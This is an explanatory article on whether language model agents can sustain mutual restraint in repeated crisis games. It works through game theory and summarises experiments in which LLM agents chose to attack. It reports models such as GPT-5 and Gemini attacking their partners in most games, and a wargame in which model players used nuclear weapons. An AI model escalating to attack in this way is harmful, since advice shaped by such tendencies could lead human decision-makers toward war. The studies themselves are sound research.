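# Cooperative equilibria among language model agents: when they are possible and why they are unpredictable

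## What a repeated crisis game is and what cooperation in it means

A cooperative equilibrium among language model agents is a stable pattern in which two or more agents refrain from attacking each other round after round, and none of them would gain by changing its strategy alone. A language model agent is a large language model whose output a program carries out as an action. The model receives a role, a description of the situation and a history of earlier events. Researchers study such agents in repeated crisis games, which last several rounds. In each round, each side chooses restraint, attack or some lesser step of escalation, and a wrong step can lead to heavy losses or end the game. The games come from game theory and the study of international relations, where researchers have long used them to represent arms races and wars in simplified form.

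The question has become practical because armed forces now use AI to prepare decisions. In June 2026 the United States launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The system does not select or strike targets by itself. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute, 97 percent of them viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. The trial lasted two weeks, and the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who has simulated nuclear crises with language models, says in Axios' *AI really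 likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but he adds that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. If two rival staffs both rely on such advice, it matters how one side's model responds to the other's. Experiments that treat the model's answer as the move leave out the humans in between, so they measure the adviser's tendencies rather than a government's.

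### How a language model becomes a player

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a simple setup to build a game around a language model's text output. The prompt states that the model is one of two agents, that the number of periods is unknown, that each agent must choose ATTACK or DO_NOTHING in every period, and that the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The prompt also ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst. The model returns a short structured text with fields for an action, a message and its reasoning. A program reads the action field, combines it with the other agent's simultaneous choice, and either ends the game or starts the next period.

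The model has no memory between periods, so the researcher decides what it remembers by choosing what to include in each new prompt. In Chupilkin's basic game, the history contains the agent's own earlier actions, messages and reasoning, but nothing from the other side. The agent can still work out that the other side has held back, because otherwise there would be no further period. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between models, agents see what both players did in the last three rounds, receive payoffs in points, and are told to maximise their own total. The prompts avoid the familiar names of games and label the actions with neutral tags, so that a model is less likely to recite a memorised answer.

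The same prompt can produce different moves because the software draws the model's answer at random. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely piece, while at 1, the value Tewolde and colleagues use, it draws from the model's probabilities unchanged. One different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different argument and a different action. Tewolde and colleagues also have their agents submit a probability for each action, from which the program samples the move, because models are poor at randomising when they have to name a single action. Some of the resulting variation is deliberate. The older model GPT-4o sometimes identified one action in its reasoning as better whatever the others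 did, but still submitted probabilities for more than one action in order to "stay unpredictable". An opponent who sees only the moves cannot tell whether the variation is deliberate.

### Four payoffs and three games

A round with two players and two actions can end in four ways, and each outcome gives each player a payoff. A player's payoff is usually labelled T (temptation) for attacking alone, R (reward) when both show restraint, P (punishment) when both attack, and S (sucker) for showing restraint while the other attacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains these terms. The ranking of the four payoffs determines what kind of crisis the players are in.

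| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to attack | Kind of crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Attack | Attack | A surprise attack brings a gain, and fighting back is better than taking the blow |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Attack | Restrain | Brinkmanship: each side wants the other to back down, and a clash is the worst outcome for both |
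| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | Restrain | Attack | Both sides prefer peace to everything else, but each would rather strike than be the only one to hold back |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, a player whose opponent holds back gets 3 points for attacking (T) and 2 for holding back (R). If the opponent attacks, the player gets 1 point for attacking (P) and 0 for holding back (S). Attacking is better in both cases, so two players who reason correctly get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

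Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Its payoffs are ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the two worst outcomes swapped (W. W. Norton, *A Primer on Game Theory*). This removes the dominant action, because a player now does better by giving way to an opponent who will not. A nuclear standoff resembles Chicken if each side would rather lose the dispute than fight the war, and the Prisoner's Dilemma if a side that expects an attack would rather launch than absorb it.

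The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses it to show how states that all want peace can still fail to keep it. No hunter has a motive for aggression, but one may suspect that another has misunderstood the situation, cannot control an impulse, or distrusts somebody else in the group. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse because it gives the others a reason to expect desertion.

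International politics adds a further difficulty, which Jervis calls the security dilemma, in that many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy was also a threat to every country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared the results if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not mention the case in which neither side built, which is R in the notation above and the outcome on which cooperation depends.

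Jervis sees fear of S as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other does, but one that would be destroyed has reason to act on the first ambiguous sign. Cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, or when each side becomes more confident that the other will cooperate. All but the last are changes to the payoffs, which the researcher writes into the prompt in an experiment.

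Chupilkin describes the game between models as a minimal security dilemma, but it ranks outcomes as the Prisoner's Dilemma does. In a Stag Hunt, an attack by a player who understands the payoffs is a sign of fear, but in Chupilkin's game an agent sure of the other's restraint would still do best in that round by attacking, so an attack may come from fear or opportunism. The prompt gives only the order of the outcomes, because Chupilkin wanted to avoid arbitrary numbers and the arithmetic they might invite, so nobody can calculate from it how large the temptation to attack is compared with the value of continued peace.

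### Policies and equilibria

Repetition changes these games because a player can base its next action on what has already happened. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that says what an agent does after every possible history, including histories that never occur. In a four-round game with two actions per side, a policy has to cover 85 situations: the opening, plus the 4, 16 and 64 histories that can precede the second, third and fourth rounds. A single play of the game reaches only four of them. A language model agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it would attack or show restraint in response to each prompt it might receive. These probabilities aren't written down anywhere, and they depend on the model, its instructions, how the history is presented, and the sampling settings. Changing any of these can change the policy, even if the model's name stays the same.

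Three policies recur throughout the literature, and all of them open with restraint:

- **Tit-for-tat** restrains in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. It answers one attack with one attack and returns to restraint as soon as the other does.
- **Grim trigger** restrains until the other player attacks once, and then attacks for ever.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift** repeats its last action after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). A player who follows it strikes back after an attack and offers peace again after a round in which both attacked. But if it ever attacks a victim who does not respond, it carries on attacking, because the payoff was good.

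When two players each follow one of these policies and make no mistakes, neither ever attacks. The policies differ only in what they prescribe after an attack. Chupilkin's game ends at the first attack, so all three policies prescribe the same action as unconditional restraint in every period the players can reach. The threat of losing all later periods, rather than the threat of retaliation, might deter an attacker there.

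A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. If two players have policies a and b and expected total payoffs u₁ and u₂, the pair (a, b) is an equilibrium when u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′ and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual attack. If randomised choices are excluded, Chicken has two equilibria, each with one side attacking and the other giving way. The Stag Hunt also has two, mutual restraint and mutual attack, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

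A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the policies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never reach when they follow those policies. Suppose that two players of repeated Chicken both use grim trigger. If enough further rounds are likely, the prospect of endless attack keeps both of them peaceful, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. But once the trigger is set off, both players attack in every round and get P, the worst payoff. Either would do better by giving way, so the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, endless mutual attack is stable once it has begun, and Tewolde and colleagues use a form of grim trigger to prove that cooperation can be subgame perfect there when the continuation probability δ, the chance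 that another round follows, is high enough. In their version, a player's own attack also sets off the trigger. Otherwise, a player who had just attacked would return to restraint in the next round even though it could foresee the other player's attack.

An equilibrium is a property of a combination of policies, so it matters which models play each other. Copies of one model play each other in self-play, while different models play each other in cross-play. Two copies given the same prompt have the same policy, apart from their labels and random sampling, so self-play tests a policy only against itself. Tewolde and colleagues therefore ran every possible pairing of their six model configurations in the two-player games.

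### Three claims about cooperation

An experimenter who reports that models "cooperated" may mean any of three things, which call for different evidence.

The weakest is cooperative behaviour: in the games that took place, the agents restrained. The record of moves is enough to establish this.

Whether agents are in a cooperative equilibrium depends partly on how they would respond to an attack, which a peaceful record doesn't show. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that continues after an attack, two agents that always restrain, whatever the other does, are not in equilibrium. With the payoffs above, either could switch to constant attack and earn 3 points a round instead of 2, because the other would never respond. Two grim-trigger players leave the same peaceful record but can be in equilibrium, because an attack would end cooperation for good. To tell the pairs apart, a researcher has to make one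 player attack and watch what the other does. Tewolde and colleagues note that unconditional defection by everyone is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, even in games whose rules make cooperation possible, so proving that a cooperative equilibrium exists does not settle which equilibrium the agents will play.

Calling cooperation dependable means predicting that the next run will be peaceful too. An equilibrium does not guarantee this, because agents that sample their answers can deviate from their strategies by chance. If two agents each hold back with an independent probability of 98 percent in every round, only about two thirds of their ten-round games pass without an attack. If both play grim trigger, the first attack also ends cooperation for the rest of the game. A small sample can miss a substantial risk of war. Chupilkin ran 20 games for each model in each condition, and even if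 all 20 were peaceful, the true rate of war could be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

Conditions may also change between runs. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report that model players found a way out of a border crisis between nuclear powers in two versions of a wargame, but that nuclear weapons were used in a version that gave one side the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, too few to establish the cause, but nothing in the peaceful runs had indicated what would happen under the new instruction. Two agents that show restraint unconditionally might keep the peace in every run as long as nobody changes them, but whoever controls one of them would gain by changing it.

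## When mutual restraint is an equilibrium

An agent that attacks a restrained partner gains now but loses the peace that would have followed. Restraint can therefore be a best reply only if enough future interaction remains for that loss to at least match the gain, and the payoffs determine how much is enough.

### The critical continuation probability

In a crisis game that ends when either side attacks, each round of mutual restraint gives both sides R, and another round follows with probability δ. A side that attacks a restrained partner gets T once, then W for each later round that would otherwise have been played.

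The game gets as far as the next round with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on. Lasting peace is therefore worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1−δ). An attack now is worth T + δW/(1−δ). Restraint is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δW/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and solving for δ gives the critical continuation probability:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−W).

With T=3, R=2 and W=1, the threshold is 1/2. At δ=0.9, where the game lasts ten rounds on average, peace is worth 20 and attacking is worth 3+9=12. At δ=0.4, peace is worth about 3.3 and attacking about 3.7, so attacking is better. Waiting a few rounds before attacking doesn't help, because the player faces the same comparison in the later round.

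The threshold falls as war gets worse. It is 1/3 if W=0 and 1/23 if W=−20, while a side that finds war as good as peace (W=R) will attack at any δ below 1. Chassang and Padró i Miquel, in a 2009 analysis of defensive weapons, state the same condition for two countries: with complete information, peace is sustainable if and only if continued peace is worth more than the temptation of a surprise attack. Defensive weapons matter in their model because they limit retaliation, which in the notation used here raises W for the side that owns them. If one side's W rises from 1 to 1.5, its threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so at δ=0.6 that side would attack but its rival would not.

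Impatience has the same effect as a risk that the game will end. A player who values the next round half as much as the present one has to halve δ before applying the formula. Tewolde and colleagues flip a biased coin after each round to decide whether another follows, so their games have a definite δ. Chupilkin's prompt specifies neither δ nor the size of the payoffs, so nobody can work out whether peace is an equilibrium of that game.

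### Grim trigger and the folk theorem

In the crisis game the rules punish an attack, but in the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the game continues after an attack, and the attacker is punished only if the other player's policy does so. If both players use grim trigger, they attack in every round after the first attack and each get P per round. P then replaces W in the condition, which becomes δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is again 1/2.

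Milder punishments require more patience. Suppose an attack leads to k rounds of mutual attack and then peace resumes. The attacker gains 1 at once and loses 1 in each round of punishment, so deterrence requires δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1. One round is never enough if there is any chance of the game ending. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and three if it is at least about 0.54.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give an example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the set of equilibria changes abruptly at a threshold of 1/2. Below that threshold, the only equilibrium is to attack in every round. At 1/2, many others appear, including peace backed by grim trigger.

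The folk theorem describes which average payoffs are possible in equilibrium as δ approaches 1. Each player has a floor, called the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the floor is 1, since a player can always attack. Any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its floor is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium if the players are patient enough. An early version by James Friedman covers outcomes that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the single round, and it uses the simplest threat, a permanent return to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in two-player games the full theorem also holds for subgame perfect equilibria, in which carrying out the threat is itself worthwhile. In their proof, each player responds to a deviation by playing the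 strategy that limits the other to its floor for a fixed number of rounds. With three or more players, they need an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

The folk theorem allows many equilibria other than mutual restraint. Suppose one side attacks every fourth round and the other always restrains. The first averages 2.25 points per round and the second 1.5. Both averages are above 1, so sufficiently patient players can sustain this arrangement in equilibrium. Constant mutual attack is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation between agents is possible, but it doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

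It also assumes that the players see each other's moves, that they know of no last round, and that they play the same game again after every move. A crisis game that ends at the first attack breaks the last condition, which rules out most of the equilibrium patterns. For example, nobody can attack every fourth round if the first attack ends the game. If the players don't randomise, and a round of war is worth the same as a clash (P=W), the only patterns left are peace for as long as the game lasts and attack in the first round. War in round ten could not be an equilibrium, because each side would prefer to attack in round nine, then in round eight, and so on back to the first round.

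### How sure a player must be of the other's restraint

When both patterns are equilibria, the best move depends on what the other side will do. Suppose the partner is restrained with probability p, meaning that it keeps the peace unless someone attacks it. Otherwise, it attacks at once. With T=3, R=2, P=1, S=0, W=1 and δ=0.9, the total payoffs are as follows:

| Own move | Partner is restrained | Partner attacks at once |
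|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 2/(1−0.9) = 20 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Attack | 3 + 9 = 12 | 1 + 9 = 10 |

Restraint gains 8 against a restrained partner and loses 1 against an attacker. If p is the probability that the partner is restrained, restraint is worthwhile when 8p ≥ 1−p, or p ≥ 1/9. A player could therefore think war very likely and still do best to hold back for one round to see what the other player does.

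At δ=0.6, future payoffs count for less. Peace is now worth 5 and attacking a restrained partner is worth 4.5, so restraint gains only half a point if the partner is also restrained, and still loses one point if the partner attacks. Restraint is at least as good as attacking when 0.5p ≥ 1−p, which means p must be at least 2/3. Peace is an equilibrium at both values of δ because both exceed 1/2.

If δ is again 0.9 but a surprise attack is devastating for its victim, with S=−20, the gain from successful restraint is still 8. The loss from misplaced restraint grows from 1 to 21, because the victim ends with −20+9=−11 instead of the 10 it would have received by attacking too. Restraint is then at least as good as attacking only if 8p ≥ 21(1−p), so the required p rises to 21/29, about 0.72. The existence condition does not change, because it does not include S, which nobody receives in a peaceful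 equilibrium.

In general, if G is what restraint gains against a restrained partner and L = P−S is what it loses against an attacker, restraint pays when p ≥ L/(G+L). With the payoffs used here G equals 1/(1−δ)−2, which gives these thresholds:

| δ | Required p if S=0 | Required p if S=−20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

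At exactly δ=0.5, peace is an equilibrium, but the slightest doubt about the other player's restraint is enough to break it. The fear of being struck first, which Jervis stresses, doesn't affect whether peace can be an equilibrium in this game, but it strongly affects whether a player should risk keeping the peace.

Weapons can make one of the two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. Suppose that new arsenals lower P and W from 1 to 0 and S from 0 to −20. War is now worse, so the critical continuation probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But at δ=0.9 the required p rises from 0.11 to 0.54. *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* separates the predatory incentive to exploit a peaceful neighbour from the preemptive incentive to avoid being its victim. In its model, weapons always help peace if the players have complete information. If they have different information about their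 situation, larger stocks can help at some levels and harm at others.

The calculation so far treats p as given, but the partner is making the same calculation about the first player. If each side needs 72 percent confidence in the other, each must also consider whether the other is that confident in it. Chassang (2010), in *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games*, studies games with exit in which players have slightly different private information. Even small differences lead players to second-guess each other, which narrows the range of equilibria. Whether cooperation is sustainable then depends partly on the payoffs from miscoordination, including S, which a calculation with complete information would ignore.

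### A known last round

Everything above assumes that another round may always follow. If both sides know which round is the last, the argument for restraint fails. In the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, both attack because no later round can reward restraint or punish an attack. In the round before, both know that the other will attack next whatever they do, so neither has a reason to hold back and both attack then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, however many rounds the game has. An experimenter can test for backward induction in language models by stating in the prompt which round is the last.

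The argument applies only to games with a single equilibrium in the final round. In a Stag Hunt, mutual restraint is an equilibrium of the last round, so it can hold even when players know which round is last. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Benoit and Krishna and by Friedman in which repeating a game with several equilibria a finite number of times produces results similar to the folk theorem.

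The argument is also fragile in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it requires both sides to know which round is last, to know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from this common knowledge makes cooperation possible.

The best-known reply concerns doubt about the opponent. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, suppose that one player, COL, gives a small probability q to the possibility that the other, ROW, can only play tit-for-tat. In fact ROW is an ordinary player who knows how the game ends. They scale the payoffs so that mutual attack gives 0 and mutual restraint 1, and write a for attacking alone and b, a negative number, for being the victim. The proof then runs roughly like this:

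1. If ROW ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, the secret is out. Backward induction applies, and both attack until the end. A first strike by ROW therefore earns at most a, and nothing afterwards.
2. With n rounds to go and peace so far, COL can restrain until ROW attacks and then attack for good. This brings n if ROW really is a tit-for-tat player and costs no more than one b if not, so COL can expect at least qn+b.
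3. By imitating tit-for-tat, ROW does almost as well as COL, since the totals of the two never drift further apart than a−b.
4. When n is large, this beats the single payoff a. ROW imitates tit-for-tat for certain as long as more than (2a−4b+2q)/q rounds remain.

The number of rounds in which anyone attacks therefore has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game, so a long enough game is nearly all peaceful. The limit can be high, though. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 correspond to a=2 and b=−1, and with q=0.1 ROW is certain to keep up the imitation only while more than 82 rounds remain. With S=−20 the figure is 882. The proof therefore guarantees no restraint in a crisis of ten rounds. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose. With a=1.5, b=−1 and q=1, the formula allows attacks in the last ten rounds, although they should occur only in the final round.

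Even if COL knows that ROW is an ordinary player, ROW still has a reason to pretend otherwise if ROW isn't sure that COL knows. COL then has a reason to play along.

The kind of doubt matters, however. In a second model, the players are instead unsure of each other's payoffs, and each thinks the other might prefer mutual restraint to a successful attack. Kreps and colleagues show that this doubt has an effect only if both players have it. Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed, because each player must still expect the other to cooperate. Fudenberg and Maskin generalise the point by showing that a tiny probability of a suitably chosen form of irrationality can support any outcome that the folk theorem allows in an infinite game, so the modeller's choice of doubt in effect determines the equilibrium.

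*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) analyses repeated games in which the players' moves affect the chance that play ends permanently. The possibility of permanent exit can make a reputation worthless even to a patient player whose every action is visible, although the paper also identifies conditions under which reputation keeps its full value. Arguments from reputation that hold for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore fail in a crisis game that ends with the first attack.

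In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues on human players and judged that it predicted the players' behaviour well.

### What human players do

Economists have a large body of evidence on how people play games without a known end. Participants play the Prisoner's Dilemma for money, and a random draw after each round decides whether the same pair plays another. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Some combinations are single-round games, with δ=0. Most participants played many repeated games in succession, usually with a new partner each time, so the data also show the effect of experience.

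The table gives the percentage of participants who restrained in the first round of a game. Here, restraint is risk dominant if it pays against a partner who is equally likely to play grim trigger or always attack. This holds when the required p is at most 1/2.

| Game in the sequence | Restraint not an equilibrium | Restraint an equilibrium | Restraint not risk dominant | Restraint risk dominant |
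|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
| 7th | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| 15th | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

Where no cooperative equilibrium exists, restraint largely disappears as people learn the game. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded from an earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), that cooperation becomes established among experienced players only where an equilibrium can support it. But such an equilibrium is far from sufficient. Even after 14 games, nearly half of the players who could have sustained peace in equilibrium opened with an attack, and the share was only moderately lower where cooperation was also risk dominant.

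A better guide is how far the required p lies below 1/2. Dal Bó and Fréchette call the required p the "size of the basin of attraction" of constant defection. In one of the pooled treatments, δ was 0.875 and both the temptation to attack and the loss from being attacked were small, so restraint was the better choice even if the partner had only a 5 percent chance of being cooperative. By the seventh game, 86 percent of participants opened with restraint. In another treatment, δ was 0.75, well above the critical value of 1/2, but the loss from being attacked was eight times as large as the gain from moving from mutual attack to mutual restraint. The required p was 80 percent, and cooperation was very low. These treatments had only 48 and 20 participants, but the pooled data also show that once restraint is risk dominant, cooperation rises as the required p falls.

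The model has only two types of partner, but it comes fairly close to how people behave. In 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers estimated or elicited strategies, constant attack, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most of the behaviour. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat respond differently to an attack, but a player who never attacks has uninterrupted peace with either.

Expectations also explain why similar groups can end up behaving differently. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to open with restraint if their previous partner had done so, and about six points more likely after a game of 15 rounds than after one of five. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that if people start with beliefs close to the threshold, their particular experiences could lead to very different behaviour in the long run. The effect of δ also grows with experience. Raising it from about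 0.1 to 0.9 increases the rate of restraint by an estimated 13 percentage points in the first game and 61 in the fifteenth. A language model cannot learn in this way if the experimenter clears its memory between games. Its expectations come from training and the prompt, and may lie on either side of the threshold.

### Can reasoning agents find an equilibrium by themselves?

Within a single long game, a model can still learn about its partner from the record of moves. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that "reasonably reasoning" agents end up close to a Nash equilibrium without any special training. Such an agent updates its beliefs about the other's strategy by Bayes' rule, and its own plan eventually becomes nearly optimal given those beliefs.

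Earlier theorems of this type required an agent to choose the best possible reply at every step, which a model that samples its answers does not do. Kang's agent follows a looser procedure called posterior-sampling best response. It draws one hypothesis about the other agent's strategy from its current beliefs and plays a best reply to that hypothesis. The hypothesis will often be wrong early in the game. As evidence accumulates, the agent's beliefs concentrate on strategies that leave it with the same decision as the true one, so the random draw no longer affects what it does.

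The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The game has no end that the players know of, and both see all moves. In the main version they also know the payoffs; an extension lets each side learn its own from noisy observations.
- An agent's initial beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", so that it never rules out something that can actually happen. For the sampling procedure, the agent considers a finite menu of strategies, and the opponent's true strategy has to be on it.
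- Play must eventually expose every strategy on the menu that would call for a different reply.
- The game must not belong to a class known as MM\*, in which learning and optimal play can't coexist. The Prisoner's Dilemma is outside this class.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, play eventually stays as close as one likes to an approximate equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem does not establish which equilibrium, and mutual attack in every round would satisfy it. It also does not establish when play converges. This is a serious gap for a crisis game that stops at the first attack, since a wrong guess during the learning phase may end the game before play converges. Whether real models meet the conditions is an empirical question, for which Kang relies on studies that liken learning from a prompt to Bayesian updating.

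Kang also proves a weaker result for agents that look only one step ahead. If each agent predicts the other's next move and responds only to that, they will settle into an equilibrium of the single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they will attack each other, because neither considers the value of future peace.

The experiments compare three procedures on one small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in self-play. In the base version, the model names an action directly, with its built-in reasoning switched off. In "social chain of thought" (SCoT), it first predicts the other player's next move and then acts. In the third, it picks a label for the opponent's strategy from a list, and the procedure simulates candidate replies over future rounds and selects the best. Each game ran 20 times for at least 200 rounds, after which another round followed with probability 0.75. The score is the share of rounds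 190 to 200 in which the two actions matched an equilibrium.

All three procedures scored 100 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma when any equilibrium counted as a success. Mutual attack and mutual restraint both counted, so the result is not evidence of cooperation.

In the harder test, the prompt named a specific cooperative target and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the target was for both players to cooperate every round. If one exploited the other, the victim would retaliate for three rounds while the offender did not strike back, and then both would cooperate again. The other games were Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different options; Promo, where two sellers take turns running promotions; Samaritan, where a helper faces a recipient who may work or shirk; and Lemons, where a buyer faces a seller who can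 cheat on quality. The table shows the percentage of the time that play was on the target path.

| Game | Base, payoffs known | SCoT, payoffs known | Posterior sampling, payoffs known | Base, payoffs unknown | SCoT, payoffs unknown | Posterior sampling, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
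| Promo | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| Lemons | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

The contrast supports the theory's claim about looking one step ahead. All of these agents were given the same description of the cooperative strategy and the same advice to expect it from the other side. With known payoffs, the base and SCoT agents never followed the strategy in the rounds that counted, while agents that compared whole plans almost always did.

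It is less clear how much of this is due to the model. The surrounding procedure handles the comparison of future payoffs that makes restraint worthwhile, and no condition let the model reason freely at length before it moved. The prompt also told both agents to expect cooperation, which set p close to 1 and removed the problem that divided the human players. Kang accordingly describes the test as one of carrying out a target under favourable beliefs. Both agents were copies of one model with the same menu of strategies, so each could recognise what the other was doing. An opponent from another developer, following a policy that is not on the menu, would violate the assumption behind the convergence proof.

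## Experiments with simple repeated crisis games

Kang's prompt told both agents to expect cooperation from each other. In Chupilkin's security dilemma, the prompt only ranks the outcomes, so the agents have to form their own expectations. Any attack ends the game. Otherwise the program stops it after ten rounds, but in the basic version the agents are told only that the number of rounds is unknown. Three other versions each change one thing: the first adds a third agent, the second announces exactly ten rounds, and the third lets each agent send a public message with its move.

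Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models: Anthropic's Sonnet, Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and smaller GPT-5 Mini. The table gives the percentage of the 320 games that ended in war.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Public messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96.3 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 | 75.0 |
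| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 32.5 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 | 72.2 |

Making the final round known to the players had the largest effect. Every game then ended in war, as backward induction predicts, and Sonnet went from 0 wars in 20 games to 20 in 20. In its logs, Gemini reasoned from round ten back to round one and concluded that it should attack at once.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the rules did. With the same basic prompt, two copies of Sonnet always kept the peace, while two copies of GPT-5 did so in one of 20 games. For GPT-5, the apparent effects of adding a third agent and of allowing messages each rest on the outcome of a single game.

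### The first round decides

| Version (80 games each) | Wars | Wars that began in round 1 | Wars with one attacker | Wars with several attackers | Share of agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 52 | 51 | 25 | 27 | 49% |
| Three agents | 65 | 59 | 14 | 51 | 62% |
| Known end | 80 | 60 | 28 | 52 | 83% |
| Public messages | 34 | 33 | 27 | 7 | 26% |

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in round one and the other in round two. The remaining 28 games stayed peaceful for all ten rounds. An attack ends the game, so no agent can retaliate or forgive, which leaves almost no room for reciprocity. The outcome therefore depends on what each agent expects before it has seen the other act.

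Agents that survived the first round behaved very differently afterwards. About three quarters of the GPT-5 Mini games ended in war almost at once. If the same risk had applied in every round, about one game in a million would have lasted ten rounds, but five out of 20 did. The agents may have taken the continuation of the game as a sign that the other side was peaceful. Alternatively, because each prompt contained the agent's own earlier reasoning, an agent that had once argued for restraint may have repeated itself. Chupilkin's design can't separate these explanations, but an experiment that removed the earlier reasoning from the prompt could.

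Nearly half of the wars in the basic game had only one attacker, although both agents were copies of the same model. Random sampling is enough to explain this. Suppose each copy attacks in the first round with probability q, independently of the other. The chance of war is then 1−(1−q)², and the observed war rates imply a q of about 0.78 for GPT-5, 0.68 for Gemini, 0.5 for GPT-5 Mini and 0 for Sonnet. These values predict about 26 one-sided wars, and there were 25.

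Whether attacking was a good reply to such an opponent depends on numbers the prompt leaves out. A copy of GPT-5 holds back about 22 percent of the time. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the previous section, that rate would justify restraint at δ=0.9, where the required confidence is 11 percent, but not at δ=0.6, where it is 67 percent.

Knowing when the game would end led agents to delay war somewhat. Eighteen of those wars began between rounds three and nine, but only one began in round ten, so few agents waited for the last opportunity to exploit their partner.

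A third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. With the values of q above, this would have raised the war rate from 65 to about 71 percent. The war rate rose to 81 percent, and the share of agents that attacked rose from 49 to 62 percent, so individual agents must have changed their behaviour too. Six of the 20 Sonnet games now ended in war.

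### What the messages could have done

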